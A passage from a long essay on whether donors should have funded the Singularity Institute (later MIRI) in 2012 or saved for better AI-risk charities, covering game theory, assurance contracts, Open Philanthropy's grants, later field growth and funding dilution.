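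Readers argued about whether this kind of pressure could work. One said GiveWell should withhold its endorsement and promise to look again only if SI's effectiveness mattered for existential risk, SI had faults that made it less effective, and the promise made it more likely to fix them. Another replied that this could be true of any charity, since none is perfect, and asked why Karnofsky thought SI hadn't already fixed its faults. This reader argued that withholding wouldn't help if SI lacked money or ability. If its staff held mistaken beliefs, it would be better to argue with them, because a good argument changes people's minds permanently and may also show the critic that he is wrong. A third reader suggested that Karnofsky wanted to correct charities' general tendency to do what attracts donations instead of what does the most good, but didn't think SI had that problem especially badly.

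Withholding money can't supply ability or correct mistaken beliefs, but some faults come from a lack of effort. In an interview that GiveWell published in 2011, Karnofsky told SI that many impressive people were loosely connected with it but few explicitly endorsed its mission. More than a year later, Muehlhauser wrote that as far as he knew SI hadn't tried very hard to get impressive endorsements, and that it was now changing this. A charity can neglect such a thing for years if its donors don't ask for it. It is hard to tell whether pressure from donors caused the change, because Muehlhauser was already working on many of the faults before Karnofsky published his post.

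Withheld money might also attract founders. An academic thinking of starting an AI-risk charity in 2012 could see that SI had supporters, but not that some of them would rather fund somebody else. She could have learned this from a fund with "existential risk" in its name, as Karnofsky suggested. Donors who quietly save in separate accounts don't attract founders this way, however much they save.

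Finally, a weak charity may keep better ones from starting. In 2010, Sinick quoted Karnofsky's 2009 warning that a small charity may succeed "financially but not programmatically", building up a community of donors who feel attached to it but don't hold it to account, and then carry on for decades without finding out whether it achieves anything. Muehlhauser, defending SI, wrote that new organisations would tend to be less able than SI to take the same opportunities because SI and FHI already had the money and the people. He meant this as a reason to fund SI, but it also lends some support to the worry that a better organisation might never get going.

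One of Sinick's opponents asked him for evidence that SI and FHI were preventing other organisations from existing. Sinick didn't name any charity they had held back. He answered that the two had probably happened to be first, that more people would become interested in the work over time, and that charities were unaccountable because donors let them be. GiveWell had directed about $1 million to unusually accountable charities the previous year, which suggested to him that donors could change this. Karnofsky thought this kind of failure was the default outcome for any new and untested charity, so his warning also applies to the entrants Sinick was waiting for.

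### What a new charity needs from the old one

Founders need money before they have results to show. Sinick wanted to give to an organisation that was transparent and accountable, and Karnofsky wanted impressive achievements or endorsements. A group that started last month can publish its plans and accounts, but it can't have a track record. If every donor waits for one, nobody pays the founders' salaries while they build it. In 2026, people made a similar case for early giving when they debated how quickly to spend the new AI fortunes.

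One participant in the 2010 debate worked for the Lifeboat Foundation, a small group that he counted as a third existential-risk organisation, with funding of about $200,000. He would have demanded no accountability or competence from the existing charities until somebody showed that other groups wanted to start. He thought donors should then fund the new groups and let them compete. He was right that a charity faces no competition until it has rivals, but his policy would have given the existing charities no reason to improve in the meantime. Donors can ask a charity for accounts and results even when they have no other charity to fund.

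New charities also need people, and SI supplied some. By 2012, FHI had hired Daniel Dewey, a research associate at SI, and SI was spinning off the Center for Applied Rationality to teach people to reason better. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong regular, argued in 2010 that SI was valuable even if it did no useful research on AI. He said its existence led people to notice a problem they would probably not have found on their own, and that they felt more comfortable spending serious time on it when they saw others doing so. He added that anyone who made technical progress could join SI instead of raising money alone.

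Sinick agreed that SI had been useful in this way, but suspected that it had already reached nearly everyone of the type it appealed to. If so, another $10,000 would recruit hardly anybody. Closing SI might still have deprived the field of most of its recruits, even if a 10% budget cut would have made almost no difference.

### Whether SI needed money to reform

The clearest reason to keep a weak charity alive is that it may later find someone who can reform it. Yudkowsky argued that donations kept SI going until it could take a chance on Muehlhauser. He wrote that he knew he couldn't run SI himself, and that the people he had hoped would run it hadn't managed to either. If donors had withheld funding in 2010, SI would not have survived long enough for Muehlhauser to reform it.

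Some readers doubted that SI had used the time well. One would rather have heard Yudkowsky thank donors for funding SI until it "stumbled across" better managers, since it didn't seem to have been looking for them. People at SI disagreed about whether it had been. One said the visiting fellows programme had existed largely to develop people for useful roles, including as replacements for the existing management. Another replied that he had never heard of this purpose. Fellows earned points for things like writing conference papers or giving people lifts, but not for improving the organisation or taking on management. When he first offered to help run SI, somebody told him he was "too competent" and should start another business instead. If he is right, SI turned down the kind of help it needed for reasons other than a lack of money.

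The cost of the reforms is also unclear. Muehlhauser listed some changes that cost very little and others that cost less than things SI had already paid for, such as apartments in downtown Berkeley for visiting fellows. One reader thought the combined salaries of Muehlhauser and the new development director were less than SI had once spent on its summer fellows. But in his later reply to Karnofsky, Muehlhauser wrote that improving an organisation's effectiveness costs money and doesn't excite donors. He feared that SI's efforts to improve might keep it from raising enough money.

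These statements are compatible. Opening a donor database is cheap, but SI needed to employ someone to do it. It could probably have paid for a competent manager out of a much smaller budget, so donors could have withheld a good deal of money without preventing the reforms, but only if SI cut the right things, which they couldn't count on. A charity that spends badly may also cut badly, for example by keeping the apartments and letting the manager go.

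Reform can also take years in charities that are no worse run than most. A reader who had watched several small charities turn from groups of volunteers into professional organisations said that the change always looked obvious and simple afterwards, and that everybody involved felt stupid for having taken so long. The first attempt to set up Wikimedia UK, which supports Wikipedia in Britain, failed before it became a professional organisation, and the second barely survived. Donors who want the existing charity to reform therefore need it to survive long enough to do so, and they can't expect its managers to change everything within a year of hearing the criticism.

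### When both donors would rather wait

Suppose SI does train the people who could start a better charity, and only two donors support the field. Each has $250,000, and SI can survive on one gift of that size. A dollar given to SI does 1 unit of good. If one donor gives and the other holds, somebody trained at SI will probably start a better charity, where each held dollar can do 2 units of good. If both give, they have no money left for a new charity. If both hold, SI closes, no new charity appears, and the money does no good.

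The table shows the good done by each of A's dollars and then by each of B's.

| | B gives to SI | B holds |
|---|---|---|
| A gives to SI | 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| A holds | 2 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Each donor would like to be the one who holds. Game theorists call this Chicken, after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If A expects B to give, A should hold, and B reasons the same way. If they can't discuss it and neither has a reason to go first, the only stable strategy that is the same for both is to give with a probability of 50%. There is then a 25% chance that both hold and the field collapses. On average, each dollar does 1 unit of good, the same as if both had given. If one gave and the other held, the average would be 1.5.

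The donors are behaving rather oddly, because somebody who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe shouldn't mind whose money prevents it. If A and B both care about the total, they want one of them to give and the other to hold, but they still have to agree on who gives. A short conversation could get them the full 1.5. If they can't talk, the best they can do is each give with a probability of 75%, which cuts the chance of collapse to about 6% but raises the average only to about 1.13.

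Donors disagree about how good the existing charity is, and that may be enough to divide their money between funding it and waiting, even if they never coordinate. Those who admire SI give to it and the rest hold their money, so the field gets both a funded charity and a reserve. Karnofsky came close to recommending this outcome when he wrote that the case for SI having some funding seemed stronger than the case for its having as much as it did. He didn't say who should provide the smaller amount. If every supporter had followed his advice not to give, SI would have had no donations, so the advice was safe only because he could expect many of them to ignore it.

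The table depends on the assumption that new charities grow out of old ones. Someone who thinks SI keeps better charities from starting would rank both donors withholding as the best outcome and both giving as the worst. The two sides in 2010 and 2012 would have filled in the table differently, and nobody had evidence to show which version was right.

### Why the size of the donor matters

A donor with $10,000 can't do much alone to change which charities exist. Suppose that SI's supporters have $500,000 in total and that, if they all held it, the chance of a suitable charity within ten years would rise from 30% to 50%, as in the example above. If each dollar contributes equally, her 2% of the money raises the chance from 30% to about 30.5%. The value of each dollar she holds rises from 0.79 to 0.80 units, so giving to SI is still better by that measure. She should also count the benefit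 to other donors, who could fund the better charity too, but only with money they haven't yet given away.

Even this probably exaggerates her influence. At the salaries SI paid in 2011, $10,000 would have employed one person for about six weeks to a little over three months, which is too short to make leaving a job sensible. Founders need to believe that they can pay several people for a few years, so $10,000 may do a lot to attract them if it brings a reserve to $500,000, but may do nothing if it is the first contribution.

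Small donors can get round this by pooling their money in one fund, as Karnofsky suggested. A commenter in Sinick's thread said that letting money build up also helps because a charity is more likely to think it worth the work of meeting a donor's conditions for one large gift than for many small ones. A large sum also makes it practical to join with others to start a new programme or organisation. Fidelity's donor-advised fund then required an opening balance of $5,000 and charged at least $60 a year, so the donor with $10,000 could have opened an account, but the fees would have taken more than half a per cent of the money each year.

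A rich donor doesn't need to pool money with others. Peter Thiel's $250,000 was more than a third of what SI raised in the year before the 2011 interview. If he had announced that his next gift depended on better accounts or a stronger research team, SI would have had to take him seriously. He could also have paid for a small rival's first year with the same sum. But withdrawing his money could have closed SI, so donors like him are the main ones who risk closing the charity that trains the founders.

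### What makes withheld money an incentive

A charity can respond to a donor's decision to save only if it knows what she wants, by when, and who will get the money. Most of the critics left out at least one of these. Karnofsky was fairly specific about what would influence him. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of replies authorised by SI, and wrote that his views would shift somewhat if Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil clearly stated their support for SI's arguments. But he named no sum or date, so a charity that met his requests still wouldn't have known what it would receive.

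Sinick went further in *Transparency and Accountability*, with a pledge that specified the sum ($2,000), the date (a year later) and the test (a two-star rating from GiveWell). He was partly responding to Yudkowsky, who had challenged him to say exactly what "the worst" he assumed about SI was, at what odds he would bet on it, how much he would stake, and which neutral third party he would accept as judge. GiveWell was a neutral judge that both sides respected, and SI's people were already in touch with it about an evaluation.

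GiveWell didn't yet evaluate this kind of charity, though. Sinick had foreseen this, and promised to urge GiveWell to look at existential-risk charities and to keep his offer open if it hadn't done so within the year. When SI's representative asked whether he would consider other criteria if GiveWell decided not to endorse such charities, he said yes. This was fair to SI, but it left SI without a definite standard to meet.

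Sinick's $2,000 was also too small to matter, at about 0.4% of SI's yearly spending. A good rating from GiveWell would have brought in far more than that from new donors, so SI had as much reason to want one before the pledge. The pledge was more useful as a test of whether the two sides could agree on any standard. One reader thought SI would gain by clearly meeting a public challenge even if no money changed hands.

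SI's side doubted that the critics would keep to their own standards. Yudkowsky wrote that nothing SI did would ever be enough for somebody motivated to argue against it. Sinick did change his conditions soon after making them, although in SI's favour. His first version also required a public apology for some remarks, which he knew only from another reader's summary. After somebody objected that he shouldn't demand a retraction without having seen the remarks in context, he dropped the condition and apologised to Yudkowsky for spreading a misinterpretation. A donor can avoid such doubts by having a third party hold the money and decide whether the charity has met the condition.

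Sinick was also giving to health charities to reward transparency. As Shulman had pointed out, this signalled that he would waste money by his own standards instead of holding it for a better recipient. Another reader argued that if Sinick thought a well-run SI would be far more cost-effective than health charities, he should have kept the money in the bank for a year to see whether SI improved. Somebody else defended him on the grounds that critics often promise money they never give, and his gifts to health charities showed that he did give. That is an advantage, but putting money in a donor-advised fund shows it nearly as well, because the donor can't take it back, and the money is still there if the charity improves.

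Planning when to stop waiting creates a further difficulty. A donor who gives up on finding a better charity after some years should, by that rule, give her remaining money to the incumbent. If the incumbent's managers know this, they need only wait. The donor's threat to withhold money works only if they believe somebody else will get it. Donors to SI could have given to FHI instead, because it worked on the same danger. But if SI would have used the money better, the donor would have had to accept a worse result to keep her word.

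### Promises that depend on other donors or on results

Economists have designed assurance contracts for situations like these. In an assurance contract, people promise to pay only if enough others promise too. Suppose a founder needs $500,000 for the first year of a new AI-risk charity. Fifty donors could each promise $10,000 on condition that the other forty-nine do the same. If only thirty sign, they all keep their money rather than giving $300,000 to a charity that needs $500,000. The founder also finds out whether she has the money before she leaves her job.

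A donor may still refuse to sign because she hopes that fifty other people will. The economist Alex Tabarrok suggested that, if the contract fails, the organiser should pay a small bonus to everyone who signed. With a bonus of $200, a donor who signs gets either the new charity or $200. The organiser would pay at most $9,800 in bonuses, since the contract fails only if forty-nine or fewer people sign.

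The crowdfunding website Kickstarter uses assurance contracts without the bonus. Backers pay only if a project reaches its target, and fewer than half of the projects do. Kickstarter has still raised billions of dollars, so large numbers of strangers can fund things together this way. But backers usually get a game or a gadget in return, which they don't get if they leave others to pay. A donor to an AI-risk charity benefits from its work whether or not she paid for it, so Kickstarter's success is only weak evidence that fifty donors would sign.

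In an advance market commitment, donors promise to pay for a product that suppliers don't yet provide. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buy vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia, for children in poor countries. Manufacturers that agreed to keep supplying the vaccine at a low price got an extra payment on early doses. Two large companies signed up the next year, and health services in dozens of countries have since used their vaccines. A cheaper one from an Indian manufacturer followed about ten years after the commitment. But the two large companies had nearly finished developing their vaccines before the donors signed, so the scheme is better evidence that such a promise can expand access to a nearly finished product than that it can get somebody to invent one. Nobody can be sure how much of this would have happened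 without the commitment.

The vaccine donors could also say exactly what they wanted, down to the strains of bacteria that a vaccine had to protect against, and experts could test whether a vaccine met those requirements. Wei Dai had asked Karnofsky for something similar, examples of achievements that would be impressive enough. A founder wouldn't rely on a donor's promise without such examples, and even with them she couldn't live for three years on money that arrives only after she succeeds. Pharmaceutical companies can wait for payment because they have other income, and SI could too, on a small scale.

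A promise to pay for results is therefore better for getting an existing charity to reform, while an assurance contract is better for getting a new one started. In 2011 a donor could have promised SI her $10,000 once it published a certain number of papers in good academic journals, which outsiders could easily check. But SI was already trying to publish in them, so she might have paid for papers it would have written anyway.

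## What happened to the field after 2012

Donors who followed Karnofsky's advice in May 2012 would have saved their money for AI-risk charities that did not exist yet, some of which appeared within a few years. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field's lines of research, counts almost no events before 2012 or 2013 and many between 2015 and 2017, although the counts depend on which events its author collected.

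### The new organisations

The table lists some of the groups that a donor who waited could have considered later. Open Philanthropy, which appears several times, is a foundation that grew out of GiveWell Labs and was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna.

| Organisation | Started | Early support | Connection with SI or its circle |
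|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | 2012 | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | Tallinn had backed SI's 2010 matching drive |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | 2014 | Tallinn, then Elon Musk | Tallinn co-founded it |
| AI Impacts | 2014 | Donors giving through MIRI | MIRI housed it |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Its founder, Stuart Russell, came from mainstream AI research |
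| Centre for the Governance of AI | 2018 | FHI, its parent until 2021 | FHI had hired one of SI's research associates |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | Open Philanthropy | Buck Shlegeris, a co-founder, had worked at MIRI |
| METR | 2022 | Alignment Research Center, its parent until 2023 | Paul Christiano, who founded the parent, had written papers with MIRI |

The Berkeley center and Redwood do technical research on making AI safe, METR tests what AI systems can do, and the Centre for the Governance of AI studies policy. By 2017, a donor who wanted to reduce the danger from AI had several alternatives to SI, though none of the groups in the table would have replaced it for a donor who wanted somebody to build a Friendly AI, as SI once hoped to.

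A cautious donor couldn't have funded most of these groups on the day they opened, because they had no track record. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* begin in 2014, but FLI's first big achievement was a conference on AI risk in early 2015. After other donors had paid for FLI's early work, Open Philanthropy gave it $100,000 for general running costs. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute General Support* explains that the foundation was impressed by FLI's past work but had some reservations about its plans.

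SI helped several of the new groups. When explaining its first grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy wrote that two other charities it supported, the Center for Applied Rationality and a summer programme called SPARC, had received substantial early help from MIRI. Open Philanthropy also sent AI Impacts $100,000 through MIRI. MIRI's largest influence may have been on Open Philanthropy itself, whose staff wrote that years of informal conversations with MIRI had contributed to their decision to investigate AI risk.

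This supports the view that a weak charity can train and inspire the people who later do better. But much of the help came early. Karnofsky first met SI's supporters in 2007, and SI was already spinning off the Center for Applied Rationality when he published his criticisms. Donors who withheld money after May 2012 could have affected only later help, such as MIRI's support for AI Impacts.

A donor who waited too long would have lost one of the two original options. Oxford University closed FHI in April 2024.

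### SI under a new name

SI changed a great deal within a year of Karnofsky's post. It sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to a company called Singularity University and agreed to change its own name to avoid confusion. It announced the new name, MIRI, in January 2013 (MIRI, 2013). SI had already told supporters in its *December 2012 Newsletter* (Singularity Institute, 2012) that the community was large enough to supply qualified researchers, if it could afford to hire them, and that a much larger share of donations would go to research. MIRI described the change as a shift from "movement-building" to technical research. Its new website had a page on transparency and a list of the top donors.

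*Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki, credits Muehlhauser with turning the charity around before he left in 2015. Nate Soares succeeded him.

Donors as a whole did not withhold their money. The table's figures to 2024 come from the filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, and the last row comes from the audited accounts in MIRI's *Financial Statements*. Donations include grants.

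| Year | Donations | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $0.66 million | $0.96 million | $0.43 million |
| 2012 | $1.01 million | $1.31 million | $0.75 million |
| 2013 | $1.33 million | $0.70 million | $1.78 million |
| 2015 | $1.58 million | $1.65 million | $2.26 million |
| 2017 | $5.85 million | $2.12 million | $7.65 million |
| 2021 | $25.77 million | $6.81 million | $29.61 million |
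| 2024 | $0.60 million | $6.51 million | $15.24 million |
| 2025 | $2.29 million | $7.66 million | $12.37 million |

Donations to the charity rose by about half in the year of Karnofsky's post and by another third the year after. He may have deterred some donors and others taken their place, but the charity never ran short of money.

MIRI spent less than half of what it received in 2013, probably in part because it no longer ran a conference, and it ended the year with enough to cover two and a half years of spending at the same rate. A donor who gave $10,000 in 2012 would mostly have added to these savings. SI was not a good place to save money either, since its investments earned $481 in 2012. But MIRI did use its savings to grow, and it spent more than twice as much in 2015 as in 2013. A charity with two years' funding can also hire people who would refuse a job funded for only six months.

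MIRI changed direction again around 2022. MIRI (2025) explained in a fundraising appeal that it had moved from technical research to warning the public and governments that the race to build superintelligence was heading for disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a team at MIRI drafted an international agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. In 2024 the charity spent almost twice as much on research as on outreach. In 2025 it spent $3.8 million on outreach and $1.8 million on research, a category that includes much of its governance work.

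The appeal dates MIRI's technical period from 2000, which is hard to reconcile with MIRI's own announcements of 2012 and 2013. Either way, a donor who gave in 2012 because she wanted a theory of Friendliness was funding a project that MIRI has since mostly given up, while one who gave because she trusted Yudkowsky's judgment about the danger might be quite satisfied. In 2012, both could have called SI the only organisation doing what they wanted.

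MIRI no longer seems to depend on small donors. It aims to hold two years' spending in reserve and expected to spend about $8 million in 2026. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $3.4 million from about 350 donors and a matching grant, then $10 million from Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together, these donations roughly tripled its reserves.

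### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he now took the danger from AI much more seriously. He gave a full account in Open Philanthropy's longer *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

In 2012 he had assumed that any really important topic has a community of experts. SI's staff didn't seem to be the experts on AI risk, and hardly anyone with relevant credentials endorsed them. He inferred that the real experts had strong arguments against SI and weren't bothering to make them. His best guess was that these arguments concerned the difference between tools and agents.

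Karnofsky then went looking for experts. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and found that their colleagues mostly had no interest in AI risk or didn't want to look unserious by discussing it. They didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which Karnofsky thought made much the same case as SI, but more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book. Instead it got a good deal of praise, Russell agreed that there was a problem, and the criticisms Karnofsky saw did not persuade him. No AI researcher he came across used anything like his argument about tools.

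FLI's conference in early 2015 settled the matter for him. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get rewards, and thought agents might be easier to build than tools. He thought MIRI was better run than before, and in particular more focused. He concluded that no academic field specialized in AI risk, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about it than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

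So one of his tests for SI was a poor one. He had treated its lack of impressive endorsements as strong evidence against it, but most of the people who could have given them had never considered the question. A donor who waited for experts to endorse SI would have been waiting for an assessment that nobody was making. Endorsements are better evidence in a subject that has experts, such as vaccines.

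His mistake is also relevant to whether neglect is a bad sign. In June 2014 he wrote that he now guessed there had been little activity because the problem lacked attention, "despite a reasonable possibility that action would be helpful now". That made the early years more valuable than he had thought, because the first useful work was still undone.

None of this shows he was wrong about SI's abilities. The grants that followed make clear that he changed his mind far more about the cause than about the charity.

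### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

Between 2016 and 2020, Open Philanthropy made four general grants to MIRI.

| Year | Amount | Period | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Uncertainty about its own low opinion of the research, and MIRI's past contributions |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | A very favourable review by an outstanding AI researcher |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | The combined judgments of a committee |
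| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | The combined judgments of the same committee |

With another $150,000 that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI to help programmers retrain for work on AI safety, the total is about $14.8 million.

Beckstead, who had argued with Karnofsky about small probabilities in 2010, led an unusually thorough investigation before the first grant. Daniel Dewey, once a research associate at SI, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research. Four technical advisers, including Amodei and Christiano, and eight outside academics reviewed five recent results that MIRI had chosen as noteworthy. Most of the reviewers found the work difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared all of it to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning,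 the method behind today's AI systems, produced transformative AI within 20 years.

MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made real progress. That may be true, but it does little to help a donor judge MIRI's progress, since it would also be true of a charity that had made none.

Because of these doubts, Open Philanthropy rejected a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. Some of its reasons for giving MIRI $500,000 anyway resemble the only-organisation argument. MIRI had worked on the problem for years while few others did, so few people were qualified to say that its approach was wrong, and if the approach was right, hardly anyone else would fund it. But Open Philanthropy's staff also tried to supply the premises missing from that argument. They thought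 MIRI would add to the number of thoughtful researchers without drawing many away from better places, and that it might improve, because some of its staff had started work on machine learning.

They also wanted to reward MIRI for describing the problem early. Rewarding past work may encourage other charities, but it is not evidence of what another donation would achieve.

The investigation also supports one of Sinick's complaints. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's manner had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI. Open Philanthropy's staff had spoken with many researchers in the field, so their view is better evidence than the example of one commenter's acquaintances, though they did not measure the effect either.

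A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI much more, largely because a researcher it rated very highly had praised MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical of MIRI's research, but it now thought there was a robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", and it aimed to pay about half of MIRI's budget.

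Open Philanthropy said much less about its later grants to MIRI. In 2019 and 2020, it wrote only that it saw the pros and cons much as before and that a committee had set the amount. MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy to cover roughly 60% of its budget for the next two years.

A small donor could never have organised such a review. If she had waited, she could have read the results for free in 2016 and 2017, and they contained far more about SI's research than anyone had known in 2012. It still wouldn't have been clear from them whether she should give. A professional foundation with a dozen expert reviewers went from having strong reservations to funding half the charity's budget in about a year, mainly because of one more expert's opinion.

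### $10,000 from 2012 to 2017

Suppose the donor put her $10,000 in a donor-advised fund in May 2012 and granted it to FLI in mid-2017. By then FLI had a track record, and as an American charity, it could accept a gift of any size.

American shares did very well in those years. If her fund returned 14% a year, a rough assumption for a broad share index over the period, and she paid 0.6% a year in fees, she would have had about $18,700 to give. With an ordinary return of 5% a year, she would have had about $12,400.

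The field grew faster than either. SI spent $1.31 million in 2012. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites a Centre for Effective Altruism estimate that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. Her $10,000 would have equalled 0.76% of SI's spending in 2012, and the $18,700 equalled 0.21% of the field's in 2017. FHI also worked on AI in 2012, but even if the field was twice the size of SI, her share fell by almost half. Measured against SI's spending alone, she would have needed about $68,000 in 2017 to keep the same share.

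A smaller share doesn't prove that she did less good. Ignoring inflation, which was low, she did better by waiting if a dollar at FLI in 2017 did more than about 53% as much good as a dollar at SI in 2012. With the ordinary return, it had to do more than about 81% as much. If she thought SI's work was close to worthless in 2012, FLI easily met either threshold. If she thought SI was doing the first serious work on the problem while almost nobody else would pay for it, FLI may well have fallen short, since by 2017 it had much richer supporters than SI.

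If she had preferred a shared fund like the one Karnofsky suggested, she could have used Effective Altruism Funds, which opened in 2017 and let donors of any size give to a fund for the long-term future. She might have been surprised that it had given MIRI more than $670,000 by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

Waiting also looked right given the forecasts of the time. In 2012, the median forecast for human-level AI was 2040, 28 years away, which gives a yearly rate of about 2.5%. With the earlier figures for a donor-advised fund, *c* was then about 0.01. At an arrival rate of 0.1, she should have waited for any charity more than 10% better than SI. Many people now expect human-level AI sooner. If the danger comes around 2030, she had 18 years left in 2012, and her five-year wait used up more than a quarter of them.

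She would at least have been right to expect new charities. The answer to Wei Dai's question came well within his five or ten years. Suppose she started with the wide gamma distribution from earlier, with a mean λ of 0.1, and by mid-2017 counted FLI, the Berkeley center and the reformed MIRI as suitable. Her estimate would have risen to 4/15, or about 0.27, roughly one suitable charity every four years. A donor who accepted only one of them would have reached 0.13.

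A donor who waited in 2012 did so while other people gave. At the end of 2011, SI had less than six months' spending in the bank. If all its donors had stopped in May 2012, it would probably have had to make deep cuts within a year, and nobody knows whether FLI, AI Impacts or Open Philanthropy's AI programme would have turned out the same. *Superintelligence* came from FHI and might well have appeared on time, but MIRI's later reforms and its support for AI Impacts might not have happened. The record shows that a single donor could safely wait while others gave, but not what would have happened if every donor had waited.

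This history also covers only one cause, which people discuss because the field grew. People rarely write about neglected problems for which donors saved and no better charity ever came. The growth depended partly on a popular book, rapid progress in AI, and a rich couple whose advisers happened to have been arguing with SI for years. A donor who cares about another neglected problem shouldn't assume that λ is 0.27.

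### How large the field is now

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 49 organisations working on policy, advocacy and other non-technical parts of AI safety, and estimates that their number has grown by about 30% a year. Another edition gives 45. *Safety Research & Resources*, a machine-written summary, puts the number of technical organisations in the analysis at 68, for a total of about 117. These organisations employ about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff, up from about 400 in 2022. These are probably undercounts, since readers complained that the lists left out many Chinese groups, and someone at the Berkeley center said its staff figure was far too low.

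Nobody seems to publish a reliable total for the field's yearly funding. Three charities, FLI, METR and MIRI, spent about $32 million in 2024, more than three times the estimate for the entire field in 2017. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* finds that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mostly Tallinn's money, recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025, including about $29 million (86%) for AI. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Longview, which advises large donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total. Longview's published running total then rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026, though some of its money may go to other risks. Coefficient Giving, probably the largest funder, gave away about $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, but it doesn't publish all its AI grants.

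A donor who cares about AI risk in general now has over a hundred organisations to choose from, but she may still have only one option if her goal is narrower. For example, if she wants to keep the forum LessWrong open, she can fund only Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs it. Much of the 2012 argument took place on LessWrong, and many AI-safety researchers still publish there. Somebody else could copy the software quickly but would struggle to move the readers and writers, so she would probably wait a long time for a better owner. She would do better to ask Lightcone what it would cut without her money.

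## How other donors' money changes the best time to give

The estimates of *c* so far assume that doing good gets 3% more expensive each year. That rate is far too low if other donors are about to spend heavily on the same problem, because they will fund the best work first and leave weaker opportunities for anyone who has waited. This fall in the marginal impact of one donor's money as others give is called funding dilution. If a cause's funding grows faster than a donor's investments, the longer she waits, the smaller the share of the work her money will pay for.

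### Kaufman's argument for giving early

Jeff Kaufman, who directs the detection work at the biosecurity group SecureBio, usually gives away half his income. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (December 2025), he considered drawing on his savings to give more. Many employees of the AI company Anthropic share the outlook of effective altruism, and the company was reportedly thinking of selling shares to the public. Kaufman thought these employees might then give billions of dollars to the kinds of charities he supports. He wished he had given more to the career advice group 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began funding it, and he didn't want to repeat the mistake.

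In his example, other donors will give his favourite charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and he has $200,000. He could split the money evenly between the two years or give it all now. Compared with splitting it, giving it all now raises this year's funding by about 9% and lowers next year's by only 1%.

To convert those percentages into good done, suppose that the good done by an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a charity's total funding, so that a dollar does half as much good at a charity with twice the money. The good done by a year's funding *F* then grows with the logarithm of *F*, so a 1% increase does the same amount of good in any year. One unit in the table is roughly the good done by a 1% increase. The last column shows the result if the new donors never appear.

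| What Kaufman does with $200,000 | Others give $10 million next year | Others give $1 million again next year |
|---|---|---|
| Gives it all this year | 18 | 18 |
| Gives half each year | 11 | 19 |
| Gives it all next year | 2 | 18 |

Giving early gains a lot if the new money comes and loses very little if it doesn't. On these figures, Kaufman should give everything this year, rather than split it, as long as the new money has more than about a 10% chance of arriving. Several readers doubted that it would. One guessed that Anthropic had a 50% chance of never going public, and another was about 95% sure that the AI industry was in a bubble. Kaufman himself warned that Anthropic could fail or that its employees might want to fund other things. These doubts are reasonable, but they would change the answer only if they lowered the chance to about 10% or less.

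His second argument was that giving early helps a charity grow in time to use later donations. Suppose a charity can at most triple its spending each year and still function. An extra $100,000 this year then lets it use an extra $300,000 next year, when other donors will be offering more than it can spend. The same $100,000 given next year would sit in its bank account. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has prepared for the new donors by building up a supply chain for cheap phones, for example.

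### Dilution in the formula for waiting

In the formula for *c*, dilution belongs in *p*. If other donors' spending on a cause grows at a yearly rate *g*, they raise *p* by

*η* · *g*

where *η* again measures how quickly extra spending becomes less useful. In Kaufman's table *η* is 1. Cook and Corlouer's assumption about spending on research implies an *η* of about 0.7. A tenfold rise in funding then cuts the value of the next dollar to a fifth, instead of a tenth.

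No cause's funding grows tenfold every year, so it is more realistic to treat the new fortunes as a single jump. If *η* is 1 and the cause's funding soon doubles and stays there, a dollar held until after that does half as much good. For the donor who was choosing between SI and a charity three times as good, the value of waiting falls from 2.6 to 1.3 if her median date for AGI is 2050, from 2.1 to about 1 if it is 2038, and from 1.1 to about 0.55 if it is 2030.

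New money might also encourage people to start charities, which would raise λ. But if *m* is 3, a dollar held for a better charity is worth at most 3 units, even if that charity appears tomorrow. Once the cause's funding has more than tripled, dilution outweighs any gain from a higher λ.

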